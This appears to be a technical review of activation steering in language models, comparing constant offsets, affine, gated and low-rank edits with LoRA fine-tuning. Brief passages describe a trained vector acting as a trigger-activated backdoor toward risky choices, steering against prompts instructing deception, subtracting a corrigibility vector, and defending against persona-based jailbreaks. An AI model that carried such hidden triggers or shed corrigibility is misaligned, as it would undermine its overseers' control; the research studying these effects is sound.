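# Which behavioral edits to language models need input-dependent steering

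## How activation steering works and what kinds of edit it allows

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, usually by adding a vector to them. By contrast, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, and prompting changes the input text. Researchers have used steering to make models answer in another language, take on a persona, flatter the user less or refuse more requests. Steering requires access to the model's internals at every step of generation, so it is not an option for someone who can reach a model only through a chat window, as Akar (2026) points out in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*.

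The simplest methods add the same vector for every input. Others compute a new vector from each input, which requires more parameters and tuning.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Each of these parts computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them, so after ten layers the vector at a position is the original token vector plus everything those ten layers added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can reach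 tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

The hidden state, written h, is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. Leaving out a normalization step, a layer does this to it:

h_mid = h + attention(h and the hidden states of earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Steering works because of those plus signs. A vector added to h at layer 13 is still part of the sum at layer 14 and at every layer after that, unless something later cancels it. (Cancelling may well happen. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons clear out what earlier layers wrote.)

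Steering also needs a direction in which to push. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which is the usual assumption, a property such as "this reply is a refusal" corresponds at least roughly to one direction u in the space of hidden states. Projecting h onto u gives a single number, the concept coordinate, which measures how strongly the property is present. In the formulation of *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), this number should rise steadily as the property gets stronger.

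The linear representation hypothesis is probably wrong as a universal law. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version, that every feature is a clean linear direction, almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the claim that a feature is a direction has a definite meaning only for a given model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. "Refusal is a direction" is therefore best read as shorthand for the claim that, in this model, at this layer and on these prompts, one direction separates refusing from complying well enough to be useful.

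### Making a vector from examples

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition, which needs only two prompts, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it at the same layer while the model processed a user's prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the 2019 model GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

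A steering vector computed from one pair of prompts captures every difference between them, including those unrelated to the behavior of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. In their method, CAA, both texts in a pair contain the same two-option question about a behavior, but one ends with the answer letter that fits the behavior and the other with the letter that does not. The researchers recorded the model's hidden state at that letter in each text and averaged the differences across all pairs to get the steering vector. Subtracting the averages gives the same result, hence the common name "difference of means". During generation, they added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

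In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes from developers, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The same method had almost no useful effect on sycophancy in this test, since adding and subtracting the sycophancy vector both slightly lowered the score from 0.63.

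Suppose, for example, that hidden states had only two numbers. Two examples of the behavior give (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average to (4, 3). Two counterexamples give (0, 0) and (2, −2), which average to (1, −1). The extracted vector is the difference, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction u, (0.6, 0.8).

A new prompt has h = (2, 1), so its concept coordinate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering at strength 0.5 adds (1.5, 2), which gives (3.5, 3) and a coordinate of 4.5. Another prompt has h = (5, 5) and a coordinate of 7, already well above the average positive example's 4.8. Steering adds the same (1.5, 2) and raises its coordinate to 9.5. Both coordinates rise by 2.5, whether or not an increase is needed.

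Panickssery and colleagues limited the steering strength because large multipliers made the text worse. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between steering effect and text quality on two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. As strength grows, the model's preference for the target concept rises almost linearly, then levels off. Its ability to produce coherent, on-task text is best near zero strength and declines from there. They attribute this to strong steering moving the hidden state out of the region that later layers can process reliably.

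A steering vector can be computed by subtraction or trained by gradient descent on examples of the wanted behavior, which gives a trained offset. With either method, every input receives the same fixed vector.

### Five families of edit

Most published edits fit one of five forms, or combine two of them.

| Family | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | h' = h + v | Every hidden state at the layer receives the same vector, strength included. |
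| Affine edit | h' = Ah + b | A fixed matrix stretches, mixes or erases parts of the hidden state, and a fixed vector then shifts the result. |
| Gated edit | h' = h + g(x)v | The direction stays the same, but a rule g computes from the input x how much of it to add, possibly none. |
| Low-rank edit | h' = h + U(Wh + c) | The edit takes r measurements of the hidden state and moves it along r directions, with r small. |
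| Learned map | h' = h + f(h) | A trained function, often a small neural network, computes the whole change. |

Constant offsets and low-rank edits are both special cases of affine edits. The matrix A is the identity for a constant offset and the identity plus UW for a low-rank edit. These restrictions on A reduce the number of parameters. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a constant offset has 4,096 parameters, a rank-4 edit has about 33,000, and an unrestricted affine edit has nearly 17 million.

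The second prompt in the example above illustrates the case for affine edits. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that CAA ignores how much of the behavior is already present. An affine edit can take this into account. If A erases the coordinate along u and b replaces it with 4.5, (2, 1) moves up by 2.5 while (5, 5) moves down by 2.5. Other methods use only the matrix. COAST, described in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), was built for models that control robots. It fits a fixed matrix to hidden states from successful and failed attempts, then multiplies each new hidden state by that matrix.

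A gate can be a simple on/off switch. In CAST, as *GAPS* (2026) describes it, the switch turns on when the hidden state's alignment with a "condition" direction exceeds a threshold. *GAPS* itself sets a separate gate for each coordinate of the vector. Some methods combine a gate with an affine edit. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suppress a concept by removing the hidden state's component along the concept's direction, but only where the concept coordinate is positive.

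The same paper gives the formula for LoReFT, a well-known low-rank edit, as h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh). R picks out r directions, so Rh is the current position of the hidden state h along them. Wh + b is a better position for this input, as learned in training. The edit adds the difference between the two positions to h along the same r directions.

Learned maps can be nonlinear. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes one version as W₂φ(W₁h), where W₁ compresses the hidden state h into a few numbers, φ is a nonlinear function, and W₂ expands the result again. Another method, K-Steer, trains a classifier to recognize behaviors from hidden states. It then moves each hidden state in the direction that most improves the score the classifier gives it, and this direction depends on where the hidden state started.

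### LoRA as a point of comparison

Many of the experiments that bear on the choice between these families compare steering with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard way to fine-tune a large model without retraining all of it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *LoRA*. Each weight matrix W in a layer multiplies an input vector z to give Wz. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has low rank r, so the output becomes Wz + BAz. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, and the method cut trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Adding BA to W after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original.

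LoRA edits weights, which adds a vector, BAz, to a layer's intermediate result, where z is the layer's input. At rank one, B is a single column and A a single row, so the added vector always points along B, scaled by the number Az. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) therefore treats a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. Xu and colleagues describe LoRA, steering vectors and ordinary fine-tuning with one expression for the change in a layer's output, ΔW·h + Δb, where h is the layer's input. LoRA contributes the first term, a steering vector contributes the second, and ordinary fine-tuning can change both.

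A LoRA can therefore move each input differently, though the differences may be small. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, split what the LoRA adds into two parts, BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ), where μ is the average of z over many inputs. The first part, the shared component, is the same for every input. The second, the input-specific component, averages out to zero over those inputs. One can measure the relative size of the two parts, and delete either one to see how that affects the behavior.

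### A constant edit does not have a constant effect

Adding the same vector to every hidden state affects some outputs differently from others, because the later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the vector and the hidden state.

The same offset can change a later neuron's output by different amounts on different prompts. In the two-number example, a neuron in a later layer might output max(0, u·h − 4), which stays at zero until the concept coordinate passes 4. The offset (1.5, 2) raises the concept coordinate by 2.5 for every prompt. For h = (2, 1), the coordinate rises from 2 to 4.5 and the neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.5. For h = (5, 5), the output rises from 3 to 5.5. For a third prompt with h = (−5, 0), the coordinate rises from −3 to −0.5 and the output stays at zero.

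Gröger and colleagues state that adding a small offset v to the hidden state h changes any later result by approximately J(h)v, where J(h) is the matrix of slopes of the later computation at h. Because J(h) generally varies between inputs, the same v can have different effects. In most current models, the MLP adds further variation because it computes two sets of numbers from the hidden state and multiplies them together. Adila and colleagues show that shifting h changes both sets, and that each change is multiplied by the current value of the other set, which depends on the prompt. Normalization also contributes, since it divides the hidden state by its typical magnitude, so a given offset has less effect where the hidden state is large.

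This is why a single vector can make a model answer in French whether the question is about tides or taxes. The vector contains no information about either subject, so the unmodified layers above it produce all the differences between the two answers.

Whether an edit is constant also depends on where the change is measured. When an edit adds a fixed vector to the output of attention, the MLP in the same layer responds to it differently for different inputs, so the total change at the end of the layer varies too. Gröger and colleagues prove, for the layer design that most of their models share, that no change to a layer's attention parameters can reproduce a nonzero constant offset at that layer's output. Their proof also covers methods that add fixed offsets to chosen attention heads. Two papers that both report using a "fixed vector" can therefore be testing different things if one adds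 it inside a layer and the other adds it after. In this report, a constant offset means one added to the hidden state in the residual stream.

A steered model can treat two prompts differently even when the same vector is added for both, so a difference in behavior doesn't show that the vector itself has to vary with the input. "Answer in French" seems to need only a fixed vector, because every input needs the same change. A fixed vector may also be enough for "refuse harmful requests and go on answering harmless ones", even though that edit should change the response to some inputs and not others. The later layers may already respond to the two kinds of request so differently that adding the same vector makes the model refuse only the harmful ones.

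## Deciding what the edit must do to each input

Whether one vector can separate harmful from harmless requests depends on where the two kinds lie before the edit. Before choosing a method, it helps to compute the concept coordinate c = u·h for a handful of prompts and write down where c should end up for each. Some of these should be prompts the model already handles well, because edits often differ only in what they do to such prompts.

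In this notation an edit is a map from the old coordinate to a new one. Six kinds of map cover most cases.

| Kind | New coordinate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | c + a | Make every reply a little less flattering. |
| Set | t, whatever c was | Refuse every request while the operators investigate an incident. |
| Limit | c, but never below t (or never above it) | Keep the model from drifting out of its assistant persona in a long conversation. |
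| Swap | 2m − c, where m is the midpoint between the two sides | Make the model argue against whichever side of a dispute it would normally take, to check its arguments for bias. |
| Conditional | c + a if some other feature is present, otherwise c | Refuse harmful requests and go on answering harmless ones. |
| Rule | the entry for this input in an arbitrary table | Answer each category of dangerous request with the warning code that an operator has assigned to it. |

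Shifts, sets and limits are easy to confuse. Suppose c measures honesty, a value of 4 is honest enough, and three replies start at −2, 1 and 7. Shifting them by 3 gives 1, 4 and 10, setting them to 4 gives 4, 4 and 4, and applying a lower limit of 4 gives 4, 4 and 7. Only the limit makes both low replies honest enough without changing the third. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out that a shift can still be the right choice for someone who wants to bias the model without fully controlling it.

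Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested three edits along one honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B, under system prompts that told the model to deceive the user. One edit added a fixed vector to every token. The other two changed only tokens whose coordinate fell below a threshold m, moving them either to a target value or to the same distance above m. All three raised honesty to between 62 and 77 on a 100-point scale, with similar coherence. However, the fixed vector damaged the model's general capabilities the most and made it repeat itself more in longer conversations. This is consistent with the fixed vector also shifting tokens that needed no correction.

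For limits, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives a compact formula, which it calls activation capping:

h' = h − u · min(u·h − t, 0)

Here u is a direction of length 1 that separates the assistant persona from other characters. If the coordinate is already above t, the minimum is zero and the formula changes nothing. Otherwise it adds just enough of u to bring the coordinate up to t. Capping at several layers, with t set to the coordinate's 25th percentile over a large sample of replies, cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on the capability tests.

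Unlike the other edits, rules can't be described by position along one direction. Gröger and colleagues tested two rules, a cipher that replaces the first letter of the input and a table of 26 words, one for each possible first letter. Nothing in a model's pretraining favors one such table over another, so the adaptation has to supply the entries.

### Why an offset cannot set a level

Adding v to a hidden state changes its concept coordinate from u·h to u·h + u·v. Call the second term a. It doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every input. For two inputs with coordinates c₁ and c₂,

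(c₁ + a) − (c₂ + a) = c₁ − c₂.

Adding the same vector v to two hidden states h₁ and h₂ preserves their order and the gap between them along every direction, because h₁ + v and h₂ + v still differ by exactly h₁ − h₂. An offset therefore shifts all hidden states together without rotating, squeezing or folding the set.

Setting every input to the same level removes the differences between them. An offset preserves those differences, so it works only when the inputs already share a level. Imposing a lower limit also reduces differences, but an offset can still meet the limit by raising some inputs more than necessary. In the honesty example, adding 6 brings the worst reply up to 4 but takes the others to 7 and 13. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the model behaves at 13.

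One known result in favor of steering vectors still requires a gate. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the affine edit that moves hidden states as little as possible while giving one class, such as toxic text, the same average as another. That edit is a translation by the difference between the two class means, which is the usual extracted vector. But it applies only to inputs from the first class, so it is a gated edit in the terms used here, and someone has to build the gate. For toxic text, they steered a hidden state only if it lay closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one.

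Even with the gate, a translation leaves the spread within the toxic class unchanged. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second edit, which uses a matrix to match the spread as well as the mean. In GPT-2 large, matching the means lowered the probability of toxic output from 0.25 to 0.16. Matching the spread as well lowered it to 0.09, but made the text somewhat less fluent. The matrix edit also reduced gender bias more than matching the means alone in classifiers that predict a person's profession from a biography. In an experiment on dialect bias the two edits did about equally well, so it is better to check for unequal spread than to assume it.

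### Swaps and reflections

The reason a fixed offset can't perform a swap is simpler. If inputs on one side need +v to reach the other, inputs on the other side need −v, but a fixed offset adds the same vector to both. Swapping twice should also return every input to its starting point, but adding v twice moves it by 2v, which is zero only if v = 0.

*Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer* (Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues, 2020) made this argument for word vectors, which earlier language software assigned to words and kept fixed. Subtracting "man − woman" from the vector for "king" gives something close to "queen", while turning "queen" into "king" requires adding the same difference. Someone must therefore know in advance which words are male, which are female, and which, like "person", to leave alone.

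They proposed a reflection instead:

h' = h − 2((h − m)·r) r

Here r is a unit vector pointing from one side to the other, and m is a point halfway between them. The term (h − m)·r measures how far h lies from the mirror through m. Subtracting that distance along r once puts h on the mirror, and subtracting it twice puts h the same distance away on the other side. A neutral word ought to lie on the mirror, where the distance is zero, so the edit leaves it unchanged.

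The two-number example from the introduction to extracted vectors had class means of (4, 3) and (1, −1), with r = (0.6, 0.8). Their midpoint is (2.5, 1). The first mean lies 2.5 in front of the mirror, so the formula subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and gives (1, −1). The second lies 2.5 behind, so the same formula adds (3, 4) and gives (4, 3). The side is computed from h, so no one has to supply it. The reflection is an affine edit, with A = I − 2rrᵀ and b = 2(m·r)r. It is also a rank-1 edit, because it computes one number from h and changes h along one direction. A swap can therefore take very little compute, but it must depend on h.

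Ishibashi and colleagues' results for capitals and countries show the sign problem. With word2vec, a standard set of word vectors, always adding the difference vector found the right counterpart for 32% of test words, and always subtracting it did so for 30%. Choosing the sign according to whether each word was known to be a capital or a country gave 64%, close to the sum of the two.

The single mirror was less accurate than the algebra might suggest. Without being told which side of a pair each word was on, it got 36% on capitals and countries and 21% on male and female words, where a fixed sign got 25%. These test sets were small, with 25 and 12 pairs. The mirror left at least 99.8% of unrelated words unchanged. A single mirror has to pass through the midpoint of every pair, and real pairs such as "actor" and "actress" don't fit that condition exactly. When a small network computed a separate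 mirror for each word, accuracy rose to 58% and 42%. A reflection removes the need to choose a sign for each word, but an editor still has to check that the pairs share a mirror.

Some methods use reflection for cases where one side is wanted and the other is not, so they reflect only the unwanted side instead of swapping the two. Herbster and colleagues' mirror edit reflects only the tokens on the dishonest side. Reflecting every token would have turned the honest ones dishonest. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) uses a probe, a small classifier applied to the hidden state, and reflects only the states that the probe marks as undesirable. It then rotates those states by a predicted angle.

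### When the change depends on another feature

Conditional edits are harder to judge because a constant offset sometimes works. Suppose a model refuses whenever c is above 0. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around the model's refusals, has c = −1, and a harmless request has c = −3, so the model answers both. Adding 2 moves them to 1 and −1, so the model now refuses the jailbreak and still answers the harmless request. The edit works because the jailbreak was already closer to the threshold, even though the vector contains no information about harm.

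If the two positions are swapped, with the jailbreak at −3 and the harmless request at −1, refusing the jailbreak takes an offset of more than 3. Any such offset puts the harmless request above 2, so the model refuses it too.

A second measurement solves this. Let d = w·h be a harmfulness coordinate, with a value of 4 for the jailbreak and 0 for the harmless request. Adding d to c gives −3 + 4 = 1 and −1 + 0 = −1, which is the wanted result. As an edit on the hidden state this is

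h' = h + (w·h) u

which reads harmfulness along w and writes refusal along u. It has rank 1 and needs no on/off switch. A gate that adds 4u whenever d exceeds 2 would give the same result here.

All of this works only if d is a good measurement, because an edit that depends on the hidden state can be only as selective as what it measures there. Suppose the jailbreak also disguises its harmfulness and scores only 1, while a harmless question about poisons scores 0.5. The edit would have to multiply d by more than 3 to stop the jailbreak but by no more than 2 to spare the question, so no multiple would do both.

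To test whether an offset can work across many prompts, one can compare the histograms of c for harmful and harmless prompts. Adding a to every coordinate has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold from 0 to −a, so an offset can do no better than the best single cutoff on the original c. If the histograms overlap heavily, no value of a will separate the two groups at that layer. The comparison requires only the unedited model, so it can be made before training or extracting anything further.

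### The best constant and the error it leaves

Most real cases fall between a perfect fit and a flat impossibility, so a measure of how far a constant can get is useful. Let Δᵢ be the change that input i needs, and let Δ̄ be the average of these changes over all inputs. If the edit adds v to everything, input i misses its target by Δᵢ − v. One can split this miss into two parts:

Δᵢ − v = (Δᵢ − Δ̄) + (Δ̄ − v)

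Squaring and averaging produces a cross term, 2(Δ̄ − v) · average(Δᵢ − Δ̄). Deviations from an average themselves average to zero, so the cross term vanishes and leaves

average |Δᵢ − v|² = |Δ̄ − v|² + average |Δᵢ − Δ̄|².

The last term doesn't contain v, so no choice of offset can reduce it. The other term is zero when v = Δ̄, so the constant offset with the smallest squared error is the mean of the required changes, and the error it leaves is their variance. With no edit (v = 0), the error is |Δ̄|² plus the variance. The share of this error that a constant can remove is |Δ̄|² divided by that total.

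The shared component of a LoRA is such a mean, and Gröger and colleagues find that it usually accounts for most of the total. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses the minimization to build steering vectors. It estimates the change that a LoRA would cause on each sample and replaces these input-dependent changes with the constant that has the smallest average squared error. Singh and colleagues arrived at a translation because, by the same identity, moving every member of a class equally takes the least total squared movement for a given average movement.

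In the honesty example, the lower limit required changes of 6, 3 and 0. Their mean is 3, their variance is 6 and their mean square is 15, so a constant change removes 60% of the squared error. Setting the level to 4 required changes of 6, 3 and −3. The mean drops to 2 and the variance rises to 14, so a constant change removes only 22%.

In a balanced swap, half the inputs need +v and half need −v. These average to zero, so the best constant vector is zero, which leaves the model unchanged. If 80% of the inputs need +v and the rest need −v, the best constant vector is 0.6v, which removes 36% of the error but pushes the remaining 20% the wrong way. Opposing directions can also cancel when a steering vector is extracted by averaging over examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that the differences between paired examples have similar lengths across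 datasets, but their averages vary widely in length because the differences in some datasets point in conflicting directions.

Squared error is a rough guide to behavior, though. In the earlier example, the jailbreak is at −1 and the harmless request is at −3. If the jailbreak should move by 2 and the harmless request not at all, the mean change is 1. Adding 1 takes the jailbreak to exactly 0, and the model still answers it. An offset of 2 produces the right behavior on both inputs, even though its squared error is twice as large. The identity is therefore more useful for predicting that a constant offset will work poorly than for choosing the offset's strength.

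Part of the problem is that a miss of a given size can matter a great deal for one prompt and hardly at all for another. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, account for this in their analysis of vectors trained to imitate a reinforcement-learned version of the same model. For small edits, the training error is approximately a squared error with a weight matrix Gᵢ for each context, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to changes in the hidden state. If the matrices are all equal, the best constant is the plain mean. If they differ, it becomes

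v = (average Gᵢ)⁻¹ · average(GᵢΔᵢ),

so contexts where the output is sensitive count for more. A trained offset can make use of these weights. A difference of means ignores them.

### What later layers can do with a constant

The points above about order and spread hold only at the layer being edited. Later layers process the same offset differently depending on the input, so a constant offset can still produce conditional behavior.

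In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was there. On new prompts of the same kind, accuracy was close to 100%.

The researchers tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries, which determine how much it draws from each earlier token. The altered queries pull in risk-related information from the trigger, so they have this effect only when the trigger is in the prompt. When the researchers restored the original queries in all layers, the trigger lost its effect. However, they added the vector to the MLP's output before a normalization step, so the change that reached the residual stream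 may have varied somewhat between prompts. The result is still strong evidence against ruling out an offset just because the task is conditional.

Fixed steering vectors can sometimes implement even rules. In Gröger and colleagues' experiments, one trained vector per layer handled the cipher and the lookup table as well as a LoRA did. They think the vectors store the table, while the frozen model already has the mechanism for looking things up.

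The fewer layers that remain after an edit, the less they can adapt a fixed offset's effect to the input. After the last layer, only a normalization and one matrix stand between the hidden state and the scores for the next word, so an offset there changes each word's score by nearly the same amount in every context. When Cai and colleagues edited one layer at a time, fixed vectors worked well at low and middle layers but got worse near the output, where longer training didn't close the gap. LoRA remained effective at the same late layers.

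They then kept a single direction per layer but let its strength depend on the hidden state. This improved results at all four late layers they tested, while a fixed-strength version with the same number of parameters did not. At those layers the learned strengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the edit worked almost like an on/off gate.

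## Trying the best constant offset first

A constant offset can fail because it is applied too close to the model's output or because it is the wrong vector. Wrong vectors are common, so the failure of an extracted vector is weak evidence that constant offsets can't work. Extraction computes a vector from examples without checking whether adding it produces the behavior, while training adjusts the vector until it does or until further adjustment stops helping. A trained offset is therefore a fairer test, and it needs only one vector per layer and often fewer than a hundred examples.

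### Extracted and trained vectors compared

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, compared extracted and trained vectors at the same place in the model. They used seven short tasks, such as naming a country's capital or judging the sentiment of a film review. To extract a vector, they put eight solved examples in the prompt, built the vector from activations at the last token, and added it to prompts without examples. To train one, they adjusted it by gradient descent to make the model give the right answers. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, two extraction methods averaged 37% and 38% accuracy. The trained vector averaged 83%, slightly more than the model achieved with the examples in its prompt. Both kinds of edit add one vector to one token at one layer, so the gap comes from the choice of vector.

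Gröger and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with nine behaviors and 18 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They extracted vectors in three ways, including the difference of means, and tested each one both at its best single layer and at every layer. They tuned the strengths on 200 instructions and then reported whichever version did best on the 800 test instructions, which favors extraction. The trained offset had one vector per layer.

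| Behavior | Trained offset | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a bulleted list | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Answer in French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Answer as a pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Answer as a grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Repeat the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Return the input's last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Repeat the input if a condition holds | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Replace the input's first letter using a cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
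| Look up the input's first letter in a table | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.17 |

They call the first four behaviors traits, the next three transformations and the last two maps. For transformations and maps, the score is the share of outputs that are exactly right. For French and the two personas, the score is the output's word overlap with a reference answer, minus the unedited model's overlap. The reference answer is what the model writes when instructed in a system prompt to show the behavior.

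That measure favors the trained offset, which learned from such reference answers and tends to reproduce their wording. In a related experiment, four models talked like pirates in 87% to 99% of their answers after seeing examples in the prompt, but one of them got only 63% of the trained offset's score. So −0.05 may understate how much pirate talk the extracted vectors produced. The gap is even wider with exact matching, which doesn't have this problem. It is also wide on AxBench, a steering benchmark with its own judge, where the trained offset scored 0.87 and the best extracted vector scored 0.21.

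### Why extraction misses

A difference of means describes how two sets of hidden states differ, but later layers may hardly respond to most of that difference. Gröger and colleagues found a large mismatch when they compared training with prompting. One of their extraction methods uses the average change that solved examples in the prompt make to the hidden state. For traits and transformations, this average was almost perpendicular to the trained offset at every layer. (The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at most 0.03.)

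They also tested how precise an offset has to be. On average over the nine behaviors, a trained offset kept at least 90% of its effect when rotated up to 34 degrees toward a random direction, and at least half when rotated up to 50 degrees. It tolerated less change in strength, keeping 90% of its effect only between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained strength, so a coarse search over strengths can make a good direction look useless.

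Still, an extracted vector can work even if it has low cosine similarity to a particular trained offset, so low similarity is no reason to reject it untested. Wang and colleagues trained vectors to make a model treat a made-up codename as a particular Python function. Vectors trained from different random starting points had low cosine similarity to one another. They were also dissimilar to the obvious extracted vector, the hidden state for the real function minus the one for the codename. Yet the extracted vector also worked well at early layers.

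A steering vector may sometimes fail only because it is added too late in the text. Gröger and colleagues found that LoRAs kept 83% of their gain on six behaviors and tasks when they were active only while the model processed the input, but 12% when they were active only while it generated its answer. CAA normally adds its vector after the user's prompt, so it may miss much of the processing that matters. In two models without instruction tuning, however, the pirate persona depended almost entirely on the LoRA being active during generation.

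### What a LoRA's change consists of

Besides testing what a trained offset can do, Gröger and colleagues wanted to know how much of an ordinary LoRA's effect comes from a constant. They trained rank-8 LoRAs on the nine behaviors and on 17 tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions and text classification. They split each LoRA's output BAz into a shared component, BAμ, and an input-specific one, BA(z − μ), estimating μ from inputs outside the training set.

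They ran two altered versions of each LoRA. In one, they replaced BAz with the same vector BAμ at every token of every input. In the other, they subtracted BAμ from BAz, leaving only the input-specific component. The table gives the share of the LoRA's improvement over the unedited model that each version kept.

| | Shared component only | Shared component removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
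| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 maps | 74% | 26% |

The shared component alone produces most of the improvement in every group. For tasks, though, the two percentages add up to 146%, whereas two separate contributions would add up to about 100%. The components must therefore be partly redundant, so that either can produce much of the same improvement. This evidence supports the claim that a constant is usually sufficient, but it doesn't show that the LoRA needs its constant part, at least for tasks.

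The 61% figure also depends on how one removes the shared component. Gröger and colleagues estimated μ at the last input token but subtracted BAμ at every token, although the average differs at earlier tokens. When they estimated and removed a separate average for the earlier tokens, 84% of the gain survived. When they removed everything along the shared direction, 75% survived. When they estimated μ over all prompt tokens, the shared component alone kept 70% of the gain, while the rest of the LoRA kept 93%. By that measure, the LoRA relies more on its input-specific component.

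If a LoRA moves all inputs in nearly the same direction, that is only weak evidence that a constant offset could replace it. On the tasks, the change that a LoRA makes to an input's hidden state has an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the shared change, but an untrained LoRA with random weights scores 0.84 on the same measure. Hidden states have a large average, so almost any matrix applied to them gives outputs that point roughly the same way. A direct test is still needed, which means removing the variation between inputs and seeing whether the behavior survives.

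### Parity on tasks, and its limits

The strongest evidence for constant offsets comes from training them directly. Over the 17 tasks and 18 models, the trained offset reached an average accuracy of 0.746 and the rank-8 LoRA 0.745, up from 0.620 for the unedited models. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.012 on any task and 0.011 on any model. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the offset had about 43,000 trainable parameters and the LoRA had 9.2 million.

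The two methods also tended to fix the same mistakes. Of the questions that one method newly got right, the other also got a median of 82% right, compared with 51% for random picks from the unedited model's errors. Two training runs of the same method agreed about as often. Training for one task lowered average accuracy on the other 16 by only 0.004.

Training a constant offset directly can succeed even where the LoRA's shared component does poorly. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, the shared component alone kept only 66% of the LoRA's gain, but the trained offset came within 0.01 of the LoRA's accuracy. On Mistral-7B, the shared component alone kept less than half of the LoRAs' gain on traits and transformations, while a directly trained offset reached 97% of the gain on traits and 92% on transformations. A LoRA can spread a behavior over both components, so its shared component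 alone can perform worse than the best constant offset.

In about a third of the task runs, LoRA improved accuracy by less than 0.05. An offset can easily match such a small improvement, so parity in those runs is less impressive. Gains were much larger in other runs. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify an article's topic, both methods raised accuracy from 0.51 to at least 0.98.

Constant offsets can also work well on long answers. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer in four base models (*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*). On two sets of mathematics problems, models with these vectors were as accurate as fully tuned models, and in several cases more accurate. A later analysis, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), found that the last layer's vector acts mostly on the first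 word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. An answer that opens this way probably continues as a worked solution, which the base model can already write.

All these offsets act at every layer, but steering often adds a vector at only one. Yang and colleagues found that training the vector helps at a single layer too, though most of their tasks have one-word answers. They also tested one behavior that needs longer replies, a preference for short-term rewards. An AI judge rated the trained vector's answers above those produced with extracted vectors or with examples in the prompt. Neither result shows that one layer is enough to match LoRA in general.

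More vectors aren't always better, either. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adding trained vectors at the last five tokens raised average accuracy from 83% to 86%. Also adding them at every fourth layer lowered it to 51%, probably because the vectors overfitted the simplest tasks.

### When the model already computes the condition

The nine behaviors don't include conditional refusal or stance swaps, and their personas apply in every context. The closest case is repeating the input only if a condition holds, where the offset scored 0.78. That behavior is conditional, but its scoring doesn't test disguised requests or arguments on two sides of a dispute.

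The published result most similar to conditional refusal is Wang and colleagues' backdoor, where one vector made the model take risks only when a trigger appeared. To explain their results in general, they suggest that the base model already represents the relevant concept and that later layers already use this representation, so a trained vector or a LoRA only has to push the model toward it.

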